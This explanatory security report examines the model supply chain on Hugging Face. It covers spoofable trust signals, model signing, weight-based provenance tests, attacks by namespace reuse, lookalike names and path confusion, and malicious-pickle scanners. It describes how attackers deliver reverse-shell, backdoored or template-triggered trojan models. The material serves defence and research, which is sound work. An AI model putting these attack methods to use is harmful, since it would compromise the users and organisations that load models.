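People who don't know a publisher usually judge the model by its registry page, which can mislead them. The fake Privacy Filter, for example, had hundreds of likes and the top trending position. A page combines the registry's own records with whatever the uploader typed.

| Signal on Hugging Face | Who sets it | What it shows | How someone could fake it |
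|---|---|---|---|
| Verified organisation | Hugging Face | Members have email addresses at the organisation's domain | Buy a similar domain, or take over a member's account |
| Account age | Hugging Face | How long ago someone opened the account | Wait, or take over an old account |
| Likes | Other accounts | Some accounts clicked a button | Open many accounts |
| Downloads | Hugging Face's servers | Programs requested certain files | Run a script |
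| Trending rank | Hugging Face | The model has had recent attention | Fake the attention |
| Model card | The publisher | What the publisher claims | Copy a real card |
| `base_model` tag and model tree | The publisher | Which parent the publisher claims | Type the name of a famous model |
| "Safe" label on a file | Scanners | The scanners found nothing they recognise | Use a trick they don't recognise |
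| "Verified" label on a commit | Hugging Face | The signer holds a key listed on the account | Open an account and add a key |

### Verified organisations

Anyone can create an organisation on Hugging Face under any name that is still free. Hugging Face staff explained this in *Organization Verification*, a thread on the company's forum, in reply to a user who complained that strangers had registered the name of the user's company, apparently Jina AI, and were using its logo. Staff pointed out that the account had no "Verified" badge. They suggested that the company open an account under a slightly different name, ask the account's owner to hand over the original name, or send a legal complaint.

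To get the badge, an organisation enters its internet domain in its settings, and its members need email addresses at that domain. Staff also described the review as manual. The badge is therefore good evidence that people with company email addresses belong to the organisation. It doesn't show who uploaded a particular model or whether the company approved it.

An attacker could buy a domain that resembles a famous company's, set up a mailbox and apply. The manual review might catch this, but checking the published criteria alone wouldn't. A safer way to find a company's account is to follow a link from its own website. The process also doesn't cover individual fine-tuners who have no organisation, so a missing badge is weak evidence against a publisher.

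A publisher's badge and account age stay the same when someone steals its login. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) cites a search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. The paper also notes that some maintainers have access to hundreds of models, so one leaked token could affect many users.

### Likes and downloads

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 7.7% of the 1.9 million models it counted had at least one like. A useful model can easily have no likes, and an attacker needs only a few accounts to make a model look more popular than most.

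Download counts are even easier to inflate. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files (by default, `config.json`) as a download. This includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching its contents. By that rule, a script that sends one request a second would add 86,400 downloads a day without ever downloading the model.

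The rule for datasets is stricter. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the site counts everything one internet address downloads within five minutes as one download, so the same script running from one address would add at most 288 a day.

The download count can also be too low. A forum reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains that downloads aren't counted when people fetch the weights without requesting one of the chosen files. Users in another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, saw all-time totals fall, with no official explanation.

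A count of separate downloaders would be more useful, but visitors can't see one. Hugging Face sells publishers detailed request logs as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan, and publishers can use them to separate HEAD requests from real downloads.

Genuine, long-standing popularity still has some value. If thousands of people have used a model for a year, somebody has probably noticed any obvious fault. They are much less likely to have noticed a backdoor with a secret trigger.

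### Model cards and model trees

Users have to take a model card "at face value", as Meiklejohn and colleagues put it, and the same is true of the `base_model` tag used to build the model tree. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier work that found more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent.

False claims about a model's ancestry have caused public disputes. In 2024, Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another project, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In 2025, an anonymous group used the models' weights to argue that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, but Huawei denied this.

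A wrong tag can also be an honest mistake. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats every declared parent model as unverified, because people often fill them in by hand and software sometimes exports references that match no public repository. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) examined a few dozen fine-tunes and found one that was not built on its stated base. Another had text weights identical to its base, so anyone who downloads it gets the original model under a new name.

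Search results are an even worse guide. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) took a random sample of 80 adapters from searches for two families of base model, and only 6 passed its checks for the intended version. Among those that loaded, 66% declared a different base from the one the researchers wanted. For example, none of the 40 adapters found by searching for Mistral 7B was for version 0.3, the intended one. Many of these adapters probably work well on their own base, so the mismatch is mostly a problem of vague names. But another 18% had weights so close to zero that they would barely change any model.

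### "Safe" and "Verified" labels on files

On Hugging Face, the file list for faaany's small app *hf-model-downloads* shows "verified" next to a routine upload and "Safe" next to every file. A newcomer could easily read these labels as approval of the app and its author.

A "Safe" result comes from a scanner. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) lists scans for known malware, dangerous code in pickle files, and leaked passwords and keys. None of these scans examines how a model answers questions. The scanners can also miss malicious files, as they did with the reverse shell in March 2026.

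The "Verified" label solves a narrow problem with git, which lets people enter any name as the author of a change. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of committing changes as Elon Musk. To prevent this, a publisher can create a pair of keys with GPG, a standard encryption program, add the public key to their Hugging Face account and sign each commit with the private key. If the signature matches, the site marks the commit as verified.

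The label therefore connects a change to an account, and a dishonest publisher can get it as easily as an honest one. It would be more useful if someone stole only a maintainer's access token, because the thief couldn't sign with the maintainer's private key and their commits would lack the label. But someone who took over the whole account could presumably add their own key.

Few users would find a missing label suspicious, because fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face have signed commits, according to research that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. The label is also hard to check independently. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, Hugging Face confirmed that it didn't publish users' keys, so git's own verification command could disagree with the website. PyPI, the Python package registry, had similar problems with its signatures and dropped support for them.

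### How model signing works

Model signing ties a complete set of files to an identity, which doesn't have to be a registry account. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which works with several kinds of key, including a company's own certificates. The steps below use Sigstore, a free public service, so publishers don't have to guard a key for years.

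1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file. Changing even one character of a file produces a completely different hash. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24d, while the hash of "hello world" starts with b94d27.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a document called a manifest.
3. It creates a temporary pair of keys. The publisher then logs in with an account such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes.
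4. It signs the manifest with the private key, which the publisher never needs again.
5. It records the signature in Rekor, a public log to which Sigstore can add entries but from which nobody should be able to remove them. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. The publisher uploads the signature file with the model. After downloading both, a user's software checks the signature, the identity and the proof, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

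One signature covers the whole manifest because separate signatures could let the parts of a model become inconsistent and would leave users with several checks to run, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

### An example with one changed file

Suppose a publisher signs a model with three files, and somebody later adds a hidden instruction to the chat template. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

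| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 4be19c | 4be19c |
| `tokenizer.json` | d07a52 | d07a52 |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 93f6e1 | 1c8b40 |

The weights and tokenizer match, but the template doesn't, so verification fails for the whole model.

The attacker could replace 93f6e1 with 1c8b40 in the manifest. All three hashes would then match, but the publisher's signature would fail verification because it is valid only for the original manifest.

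The attacker can also sign the edited manifest with their own key. The hashes and the signature are then both valid, and only the signer's name is wrong. Users will catch this only if they know whose signature to expect. For instance, IBM's command for verifying its Granite models includes the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. A company that relies on signatures needs a list of such identities, which is another form of allowlist.

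The attacker could also delete the signature, and users might not notice. Signing therefore gives little protection unless users refuse unsigned copies of models that the publisher normally signs.

This holds only if the publisher signed every file. If they had signed only the weights, the altered template would have gone unnoticed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign all the files, because they treat templates and settings as freely editable.

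### What the public log adds

Someone who steals a publisher's login can produce a signature in the publisher's name. The log can't prevent this, but it records the signature, so a publisher who monitors the log will find it and can warn users. Meiklejohn and colleagues borrowed the idea from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets website owners discover certificates issued in their name without permission.

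The log also makes it harder to give one victim a special version of a model, since users can check that their version matches everyone else's. It does not record where a copy came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file uploaded to two registries has the same signature on both. This helps people who download from mirrors, because if a stranger re-uploads a signed model unchanged, the original publisher's signature is still valid and users don't have to trust the stranger.

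### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NGC displays a "Signed" badge on a model's page, and its command-line tool has a "Has Signed Version" column. One of the signed models is Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature is NVIDIA's, not Meta's, and shows that NVIDIA released that copy.

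OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's registry, automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and displayed a "signed" status. The site would also sign a fake account's uploads, under the fake account's name, so users would still have to know which account is Meta's to tell whether a model came from Meta. OpenSSF therefore goes too far when it says that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a fake account.

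IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. Ollama displays download counts, but these did not show that its copy of the timdedid model was bad. Comparing hashes identifies such a copy only if someone has already published the bad file's hash.

Few programs check signatures automatically. NVIDIA and IBM tell users to install a separate tool and run it by hand before they load the model, and the usual `from_pretrained` call doesn't appear to check signatures. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that publishers have started to sign models, but that checking signatures when company servers download models "remains manual". Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to KServe, a popular system for running models on clusters of servers, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026. Red Hat already ships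 a tool that checks models on servers where an administrator has switched it on.

The time it takes to check a model's signature is a poor reason not to do it. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured signing times in response to the view that signing is premature and takes too many resources. On a powerful server, hashing and signing the 30 GB of files for Llama-3.1-8B took 1.5 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model they tried, took about 32 minutes for a repository of nearly 2.3 TB. Most of the time is spent reading files from disk, so Kliukovkin suggests hashing a model while it downloads. This added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate hashing pass afterwards added up to 53%.

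### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a particular identity released these exact files. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, it does not show what the model does or how the publisher made it. A signed model may contain an attacker's backdoor, or may no longer refuse harmful requests because of an honest beginner's mistake. The identity may be just an email address created that morning.

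A publisher can sign further claims, such as the training data they used or a test score. CoSAI recommends this to make publishers accountable. Nobody can alter a signed claim without breaking the signature, so if the claim turns out to be false, users know whom to stop trusting. Losing that trust would hurt a company with a reputation much more than someone using a throwaway account. CoSAI also recommends signing as soon as training ends, since an insider could otherwise change the model before publication.

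A signature on the original weights also doesn't cover a quantised copy, which is a smaller version, made by someone else. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write quantisation as *Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*), where *Q* is the quantised file, *W* the original weights, *θ* the quantisation settings, *C* the data used to decide which weights need the most precision, *M* the tokenizer, template and other metadata, and *E* the software and hardware used. If all of these were public, anyone could repeat the process and check that *Q* came out identical.

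Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, and none recorded enough to allow this. The missing part was always *E*, for which the GGUF format has no field. *E* matters because some builds of the software combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once instead of twice, which changes some of the stored numbers.

It is possible to reproduce the files, so the result of zero out of 198 mainly reflects poor record-keeping. In a trial on four repositories, the model cards didn't give enough information to reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. Once Liu and Tsai supplied the rounding setting and, for some models, the precision used for each block of weights, they could rebuild seven of eight quantised files exactly on ordinary PC processors. A single compiler setting also gave the same output on every machine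 they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

The person who made a quantised copy of a model could sign it, but the signature would prove only who made the copy. Even rebuilding the copy perfectly from the original can't reveal that someone trained the original to misbehave once quantised, because an honest quantisation would reproduce that behaviour.

### Tests that compare weights

Users can find out where a model came from by comparing its weights with those of the suspected parent, without relying on the `base_model` tag, because fine-tuning leaves most of the parent's weights nearly unchanged. Models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights, even if they have the same design.

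The simplest test treats the weights of each model as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is close to 1 for a model and its descendant, and close to 0 for unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

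Their tool, modelDNA, combines this measure with three others. It reads a sample of 100 to 300 MB from the registry instead of downloading about 15 GB, and takes around two minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. It then compares the sample with a library of 37 base models and estimates the probability that the model descends from one of them.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose parents the publishing organisations had documented outside the tag. It identified the right parent for all 13 related models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability it assigned to a true parent was 0.94, and the highest it assigned to an unrelated model was 0.66.

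These are excellent results from a small test. If the cases were independent, zero false alarms in 107 cases would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%, and identifying all 13 descendants would be compatible with missing one in five. The same models appeared in many pairs, so the cases weren't fully independent and the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, although its makers built it by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It also can't detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate another's answers, because the new model inherits no weights.

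A dishonest publisher can also disguise a copy. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so the publisher can shuffle them without changing any of the model's answers. The weights then sit in different positions, and the cosine similarity falls. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get around this by multiplying the matrix that leads into these units by the one that leads out of them. If *P* is the shuffle, the product stays the same:

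(*W*ₒᵤₜ*P*ᵀ)(*PW*ᵢₙ) = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ

Trained models of this type tend to have a similar pattern along the diagonal of the product, even when they are unrelated. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average diagonal value from each diagonal entry and compare what remains.

The method separated related from unrelated models perfectly in two small benchmarks, one of which used language models with only 30 million parameters. It also correctly classified ten public models, three descended from LLaMA-2 and seven trained independently with a similar design. The method shows only that two models share an ancestor, so settling a dispute over who copied whom still requires other evidence, such as release dates.

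Weight comparisons are most useful for catching false claims about which base model was fine-tuned, such as a "Llama fine-tune" that wasn't made from Llama. They can't show that a model has no backdoor. The credential-stealing models in the SilentCall experiment would probably pass any of these tests, because they really were fine-tunes of Qwen3.

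## How can a trusted model name deliver someone else's model?

Few people verify a model's weights before loading it. They rely on its name, as do most allowlists. But the registry controls which files are downloaded under a name such as `publisher/model`, and those files can change after a company has approved the name.

In some attacks the name is correct but a stranger controls the account behind it, so an allowlist lets the files through. In others the user doesn't notice that the name is wrong, and an allowlist will usually block the download.

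### Deleted and renamed accounts

Only one Hugging Face account can have a given name at a time. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register the name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security research team, explained in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker can exploit this.

In one fictional example, an organisation called DentalAI publishes a model called toothfAIry that finds cavities in dental images. Developers build it into diagnostic tools, which load it as `DentalAI/toothfAIry`. Then DentalAI deletes its account, and the tools get an error when they try to load the model. A stranger registers the name DentalAI and uploads a harmful model called toothfAIry. The error goes away, and the tools load the stranger's model.

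In a second version of the story, Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and deletes the DentalAI account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the tools keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If somebody then registers DentalAI again and uploads a model under the old name, the redirect stops and the tools download that model instead.

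| Stage | What `DentalAI/toothfAIry` returns after a deletion | What it returns after a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| DentalAI's account exists | The original model | The original model |
| The account is gone and its name is free | An error (HTTP code 404) | The original model, through a redirect (HTTP code 307) |
| A stranger has registered the name and uploaded a model | The stranger's model | The stranger's model |

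The transfer is more dangerous because it causes no error. After a deletion, a tool's maintainers will probably notice the error and look for another model, so the remaining victims are more likely to be people who run old code or follow an old tutorial. After a transfer, even a well-maintained tool can suddenly switch to the stranger's model. The attacker could also add malicious code to a copy of the real toothfAIry, which is still public under its new name, so that the tool would still find cavities.

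According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, an administrator of one organisation can transfer a model to another organisation where they have write permission. Renaming a model within the same account is less risky than transferring it, because only that account can create another model under the old name.

An allowlist doesn't help in either case. If a hospital approved DentalAI in 2024 because it trusted the people running it, DentalAI stays on the hospital's allowlist after those people leave and the stranger takes over.

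Before Unit 42 found the problem, Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted by the Hugging Face AIJacking Attack* had described the same trick with renamed accounts. Its researchers collected old model names from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, and checked whether each one redirected. They found tens of accounts whose old names could be taken over, though the archive had missed many pages. Legit Security managed to register one of these names, `sberbank-ai`, which had belonged to `ai-forever`, an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

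### Tests on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

Many companies get models through a cloud provider's catalogue instead of directly from Hugging Face, and may assume that the provider has checked them. Saraf and Balassiano tested two of these catalogues.

The first was Model Garden, part of Google's Vertex AI platform. It lets customers deploy certain Hugging Face models, and a green check mark shows that Google has verified that a model can be deployed. The researchers found several models that still had the mark although their publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell under the original model's name. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, the shell gave them access to the environment that ran the model, a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google Cloud.

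The second test, on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, worked the same way. The researchers found models in the catalogue whose publishers no longer existed, registered one of those publishers' names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell. This time they obtained the permissions of the Azure endpoint (the service that runs the model and answers requests), which would give an attacker a first foothold in a customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code from both models after the tests.

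Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which stops customers from deploying them. This should catch most abandoned names. But if the scan only checks whether the publisher's account exists, it could miss a deleted name that an attacker registers before the next scan. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but mentions no change by either.

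Kaggle also offers thousands of models that came from Hugging Face. Unit 42 found that several of these had reusable names, so a Kaggle user could receive a stranger's model without visiting Hugging Face.

Unit 42 also searched GitHub for code that downloads Hugging Face models, extracted the model names and checked whether each publisher still existed. Thousands of open-source projects, including some well-known ones, referred to models whose publisher name a stranger could register. Some of these references were in places that a reviewer might skip, such as the default value of a command-line option. Others were in model cards, documentation and example notebooks, which people copy code from.

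These numbers measure exposure to the attack rather than actual harm. The tests prove that the attack works on real platforms, but neither Unit 42 nor Legit Security names a victim. An attacker would also need to find an available name that people still use, which Legit Security did by patiently searching a public archive.

### What Hugging Face has done about reused names

Legit Security asked Hugging Face to retire old names automatically, as GitHub does. Hugging Face disagreed, according to Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023). Its staff already added popular names to a blocklist by hand, and they added `sberbank-ai` after the report. The list had missed a name with 250,000 downloads, so it probably missed many less popular ones.

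Two years later, Saraf and Balassiano could still register abandoned names. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced automatic retirement of such names since then. In 2026 it announced several improvements to account security, but those protect accounts that still exist.

Names of dormant accounts are safer. In *Claiming inactive username*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asked how to take over a name that seemed unused and was told that Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. An abandoned account therefore keeps its name occupied, which leaves the people who use its models safer than if the publisher had closed it.

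Some people have a legitimate reason to reuse a deleted name. In another thread, *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, users who had made mistakes while setting up accounts asked staff to delete them so that they could start over. A permanent ban on reusing deleted names would stop them from using the same names again. But these accounts were new and presumably had few or no users. Hugging Face could free the names of such accounts and retire any name under which people had downloaded a model. Some software registries already do something similar by putting a placeholder package where a deleted one used to be, according to Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*. The article also quotes a researcher at the software company Sonatype who regards the attack as an old one under a new name.

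### Lookalike names

An attacker who can't get the real name can register a similar one. This is called typosquatting, and it works because people mistype names or read them carelessly. A full model name on Hugging Face contains the publisher's name and the model's name, so an attacker can imitate the first and copy the second exactly. *TypoSmart* (2025) gives the example `qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased`, in which q replaces both g's in "google".

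Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes organisations on Hugging Face that used the names of well-known companies. One of these organisations offered a model file that stole data. The real company had never registered its name there, so a stranger could own the account with exactly the right name.

The largest academic count of imitations comes from researchers at two Chinese universities, who presented it at a software engineering conference in June 2025. They compared 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with the 100 most downloaded ones and identified 1,574 as potentially malicious imitations. About 164 of these (10.4%) had suspicious and harmful characteristics, or roughly 1 in 6,200 of the models examined. Among 127,011 organisations, they found 302 with imitative names, and about 14 of those (4.8%) showed explicit malicious intent. They also found 625 cases of imitation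 among datasets, and a sample suggested that about two-fifths were deliberate impersonations.

A similar name is weak evidence of impersonation on a model registry, because people routinely keep the original name when they upload a fine-tune or a quantised copy. Nine-tenths of the 1,574 similarly named models had no harmful characteristics. However, the researchers looked only for imitations of the top 100 models, so they would have missed fake versions of any others.

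Some fakes don't rely on misspelling. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* calls `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` a typosquat, but "Open-OSS" isn't a likely misspelling of "openai". A program that checks for names one or two letters away from a famous one would catch `qooqle-bert` but miss `Open-OSS`. An allowlist would block both, as long as whoever wrote it had found the right account.

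### Model confusion

A developer can also download a stranger's model without meaning to download anything. The `from_pretrained` function accepts either the name of a public model or the path to a folder on the developer's machine, and the two can look identical. For example, `checkpoints/some-model` could be a local folder or a public model from an account called `checkpoints`. If the local folder doesn't exist, the library looks on Hugging Face.

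Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes how an attacker could exploit predictable folder names. Developers often save their fine-tunes in folders with such names, then share the code without the models. The attacker registers the folder's name as an account and uploads a model with the expected name. Anyone who runs the shared code without the local files gets the attacker's model.

Whether this works depends on small differences in the code. The table covers the case where the attacker owns the account `checkpoints` and the local model is missing.

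| What the developer passes to `from_pretrained` | Result |
|---|---|
| `"checkpoints/some-model", trust_remote_code=True` | The attacker's code runs |
| `"checkpoints/some-model"` | The attacker's model loads |
| `"./checkpoints/some-model"` | An error, because `./` means a local folder |
| `"another-directory/checkpoints/some-model"` | An error, because a public name has only two parts |
| `"checkpoints/some-model", local_files_only=True` | An error, because the setting forbids downloads |

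Checkmarx, a software security company, registered the unclaimed name `checkpoints` and several others so that attackers couldn't take them. It had seen `checkpoints` used as a folder name in an official code sample from a Fortune 500 company, and `outputs` in code from a Fortune 100 company. The Fortune 500 company's sample also allowed remote code to run, so it could have run an attacker's program without any changes. That company fixed the sample within a day of the report.

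Other people had already taken some names of this kind, including `pretrained`, which matches a folder in the open-source audio project Amphion. Checkmarx found no malicious activity under those names and couldn't tell why their owners had chosen them, though some may simply have liked the name.

Checkmarx first reported the problem to Hugging Face on 22 October 2025. It is easier to fix than namespace reuse because the developer controls the code and only has to add `./` to the path. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` on a machine blocks all downloads from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team recommends that large organisations use an allowlist, which would help here because they are unlikely to approve a publisher called `checkpoints`.

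### Stolen accounts and breaches of the registry

An attacker with a publisher's password or access token doesn't need to imitate anyone, because they can replace the files in the real repository.

Access tokens are the easier target because people paste them into code and then publish the code. In November 2023, the security company Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub and found 1,681 valid tokens exposed. SecurityWeek reports that they gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Many tokens only let their holder read files, but 655 users' tokens also had write permission, and 77 of those could change organisations' repositories.

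Those tokens were reported a while ago, but people still leak keys. Legit Security has since found thousands of working keys leaked in Hugging Face Spaces. Some are for other services, so the number of Hugging Face tokens may be much smaller.

Hugging Face has made it easier for publishers to avoid long-lived tokens. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), an automated build system on GitHub or GitLab can publish a model by proving its own identity, so the publisher has no stored token to leak. Enterprise organisations can also create service accounts, whose tokens give each automated job only the access it needs. The *Changelog* also lists passkey sign-in, which lets people use a fingerprint or security key instead of a password. Publishers choose whether to adopt these measures, and a user who downloads a model has no obvious way to tell whether its publisher has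 done so.

After the July 2026 intrusion into the registry itself, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models. That is weaker than saying nothing had changed, and users have to rely on the company's own investigation. Users who had recorded their files' hashes before July, or who check a publisher's signature, could confirm that the models they use had not been altered.

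### Pinning a revision

Most of these attacks deliver new files under an old name, so the simplest defence is to request the old files. In Transformers, a developer does this by adding a commit hash to the call that loads the model, as in `from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry", revision="<commit hash>")`. Both Hugging Face and Unit 42 recommend this practice, called revision pinning.

Git calculates a commit's hash from the files and their history, so a stranger can't choose it. Suppose a stranger registers DentalAI and uploads a new toothfAIry. The new repository doesn't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails. If the stranger had kept a copy of the original repository and uploaded its whole history, the pinned commit would exist, but it would contain DentalAI's original files. Pinning also works against a stolen account, because the thief can add new commits but can't change what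 an old hash refers to.

Developers can easily leave gaps:

- The separate call for the tokenizer and chat template needs its own `revision`. Otherwise the weights stay fixed while the template follows the latest version.
- A label such as `v1.0` is not a pin, because whoever controls the account can move it to a different commit.
- A developer who pins an adapter has to pin its base model as well.

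Without a pin, the files a user downloads might change more often than they expect. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted 1,282,874 file changes across 52,227 repositories of language models, or about 25 per repository. Most of the changes were presumably harmless, and only 1% were to code files. A team that moves its pin to a newer commit will therefore rarely have new code to read, but should read it closely when it does.

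A user who pins a model still requests its files from the registry, so someone who had taken control of the registry could send different files. The user would notice only if their software checked the files' hashes.

### Keeping an internal copy

For sensitive systems, Unit 42 advises scanning and checking the repository, copying all of it to storage the company controls, and loading the model from there. Later changes on the public registry then have no effect. The company also keeps its model if the publisher deletes the account, whereas a pinned download would only produce an error.

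The table compares these defences with an allowlist of publishers. It assumes that the company pinned or copied the model before the attack.

| Attack | Allowlist | Pinned commit | Internal copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger registers a deleted name | Doesn't help | Stops it | Stops it |
| A thief changes files in a real account | Doesn't help | Stops it | Stops it |
| An intruder changes files on the registry | Doesn't help | Helps if software checks the hashes | Stops it |
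| A user picks a lookalike name | Stops it, unless the fake is on the list | Doesn't help | Doesn't help if the copy is of the fake |
| Code mistakes a local path for a public name | Stops it | Rarely applies, since developers don't pin local folders | Stops it if machines can't reach the public registry |

An allowlist guards against wrong names, and a pin adds protection when a correct name has passed to a new owner.

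Neither a pin nor a copy helps if the first download was bad. Someone who pinned the fake Privacy Filter's commit would have got the same malware every time. Pinning the Mir2k models would have kept out the template that activated the trojan only if the pin dated from before 26 November.

The other drawback of pinning is that users don't get fixes automatically. If a publisher corrects a faulty chat template or replaces a pickle file with safetensors, users who pinned the old version keep it. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) measured this trade-off for npm, the JavaScript package registry, by simulating which versions users would have installed at different times in the past. As expected, pinning left them with more outdated and vulnerable packages. More surprisingly, when a project had many dependencies, pinning only the direct ones increased its exposure to malicious updates.

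The surprising result probably doesn't apply to models, because it comes from how npm chooses versions across a large web of packages. A model has at most a few such dependencies, and a developer can pin them all. Missed fixes are still a problem, but a new version of a model may answer differently or refuse less, so a company has to test it before switching anyway.

When Hugging Face disables a malicious model, new downloads from the site stop, but a company's internal server will keep supplying its own copy, as Ollama did with one of the timdedid models. The company needs to record each copy's source and commit so that someone can find the bad one and delete it.

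## Can scanning and testing replace trust in the publisher?

If people could judge a model from its files alone, they wouldn't need an allowlist of publishers. Scanners come fairly close to making this possible for harmful code, especially if users also accept only safetensors files and refuse to run remote code. But scanners don't help with backdoors in the weights, and the methods that do have so far worked mostly on small models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

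### Lists of forbidden functions

A static scanner examines a model file without running it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses on uploads, finds the functions a pickle would call and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. ModelScan works the same way and also covers some Keras and TensorFlow formats.

No list of forbidden functions is complete. Python and its popular libraries contain many functions that can start a program indirectly, and an attacker needs only one that the scanner's developers overlooked. Longer lists cause more false alarms, because the same function can be harmless in one model and harmful in another. For example, ModelScan forbids `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name. Ordinary models use it routinely, so the scanner flags some harmless models.

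### Lists of permitted functions

PickleBall, a tool Kellas and colleagues presented in 2025, instead analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, identifies which functions a genuine model needs, and blocks everything else when the file loads. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting also allows only approved functions, but it uses one short list for all models.

Ali and Case report that PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in a public collection but also refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones, or 20%. Some of these 51 relied on functions from older versions of a library. Users can tolerate that rate if they can pick a similar model or look for a safetensors copy, but someone who needs one particular old model will be tempted to switch the tool off.

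### Watching what a model does

A runtime monitor loads the model in a controlled environment and records what happens. Ali and Case built one called ModelShield, the system behind the large search of Hugging Face described earlier. It works in four steps:

1. It identifies the file format and makes up a suitable input, such as a random image for a model that classifies pictures.
2. It loads and runs the model in a separate process with limits on time and memory.
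3. It records system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It also notes which loading or running step caused each call.
4. It compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of known attacks.

The third step matters because loading a harmless model can produce thousands of system calls. An earlier monitoring tool didn't track where the calls came from, and 84% of the models it flagged were harmless.

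The patterns also require several connected events. In one pattern for stolen credentials, the model has to open a file of keys, read it, connect to an outside address and send data through it. ModelShield also checks that the amount sent roughly matches the amount read. A model that reads a sensitive file and does nothing else therefore raises no alarm.

### How the scanners compare

Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools on three sets of files: the collection used for PickleBall, 29 published evasion variants (attacks that researchers had designed to get past scanners), and the 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face.

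| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models flagged, of 252 | Evasion variants caught, of 29 | Hugging Face models caught, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 9 | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 14 | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 18 | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 19 | 38 (93%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | – | – |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 29 | 41, by definition |

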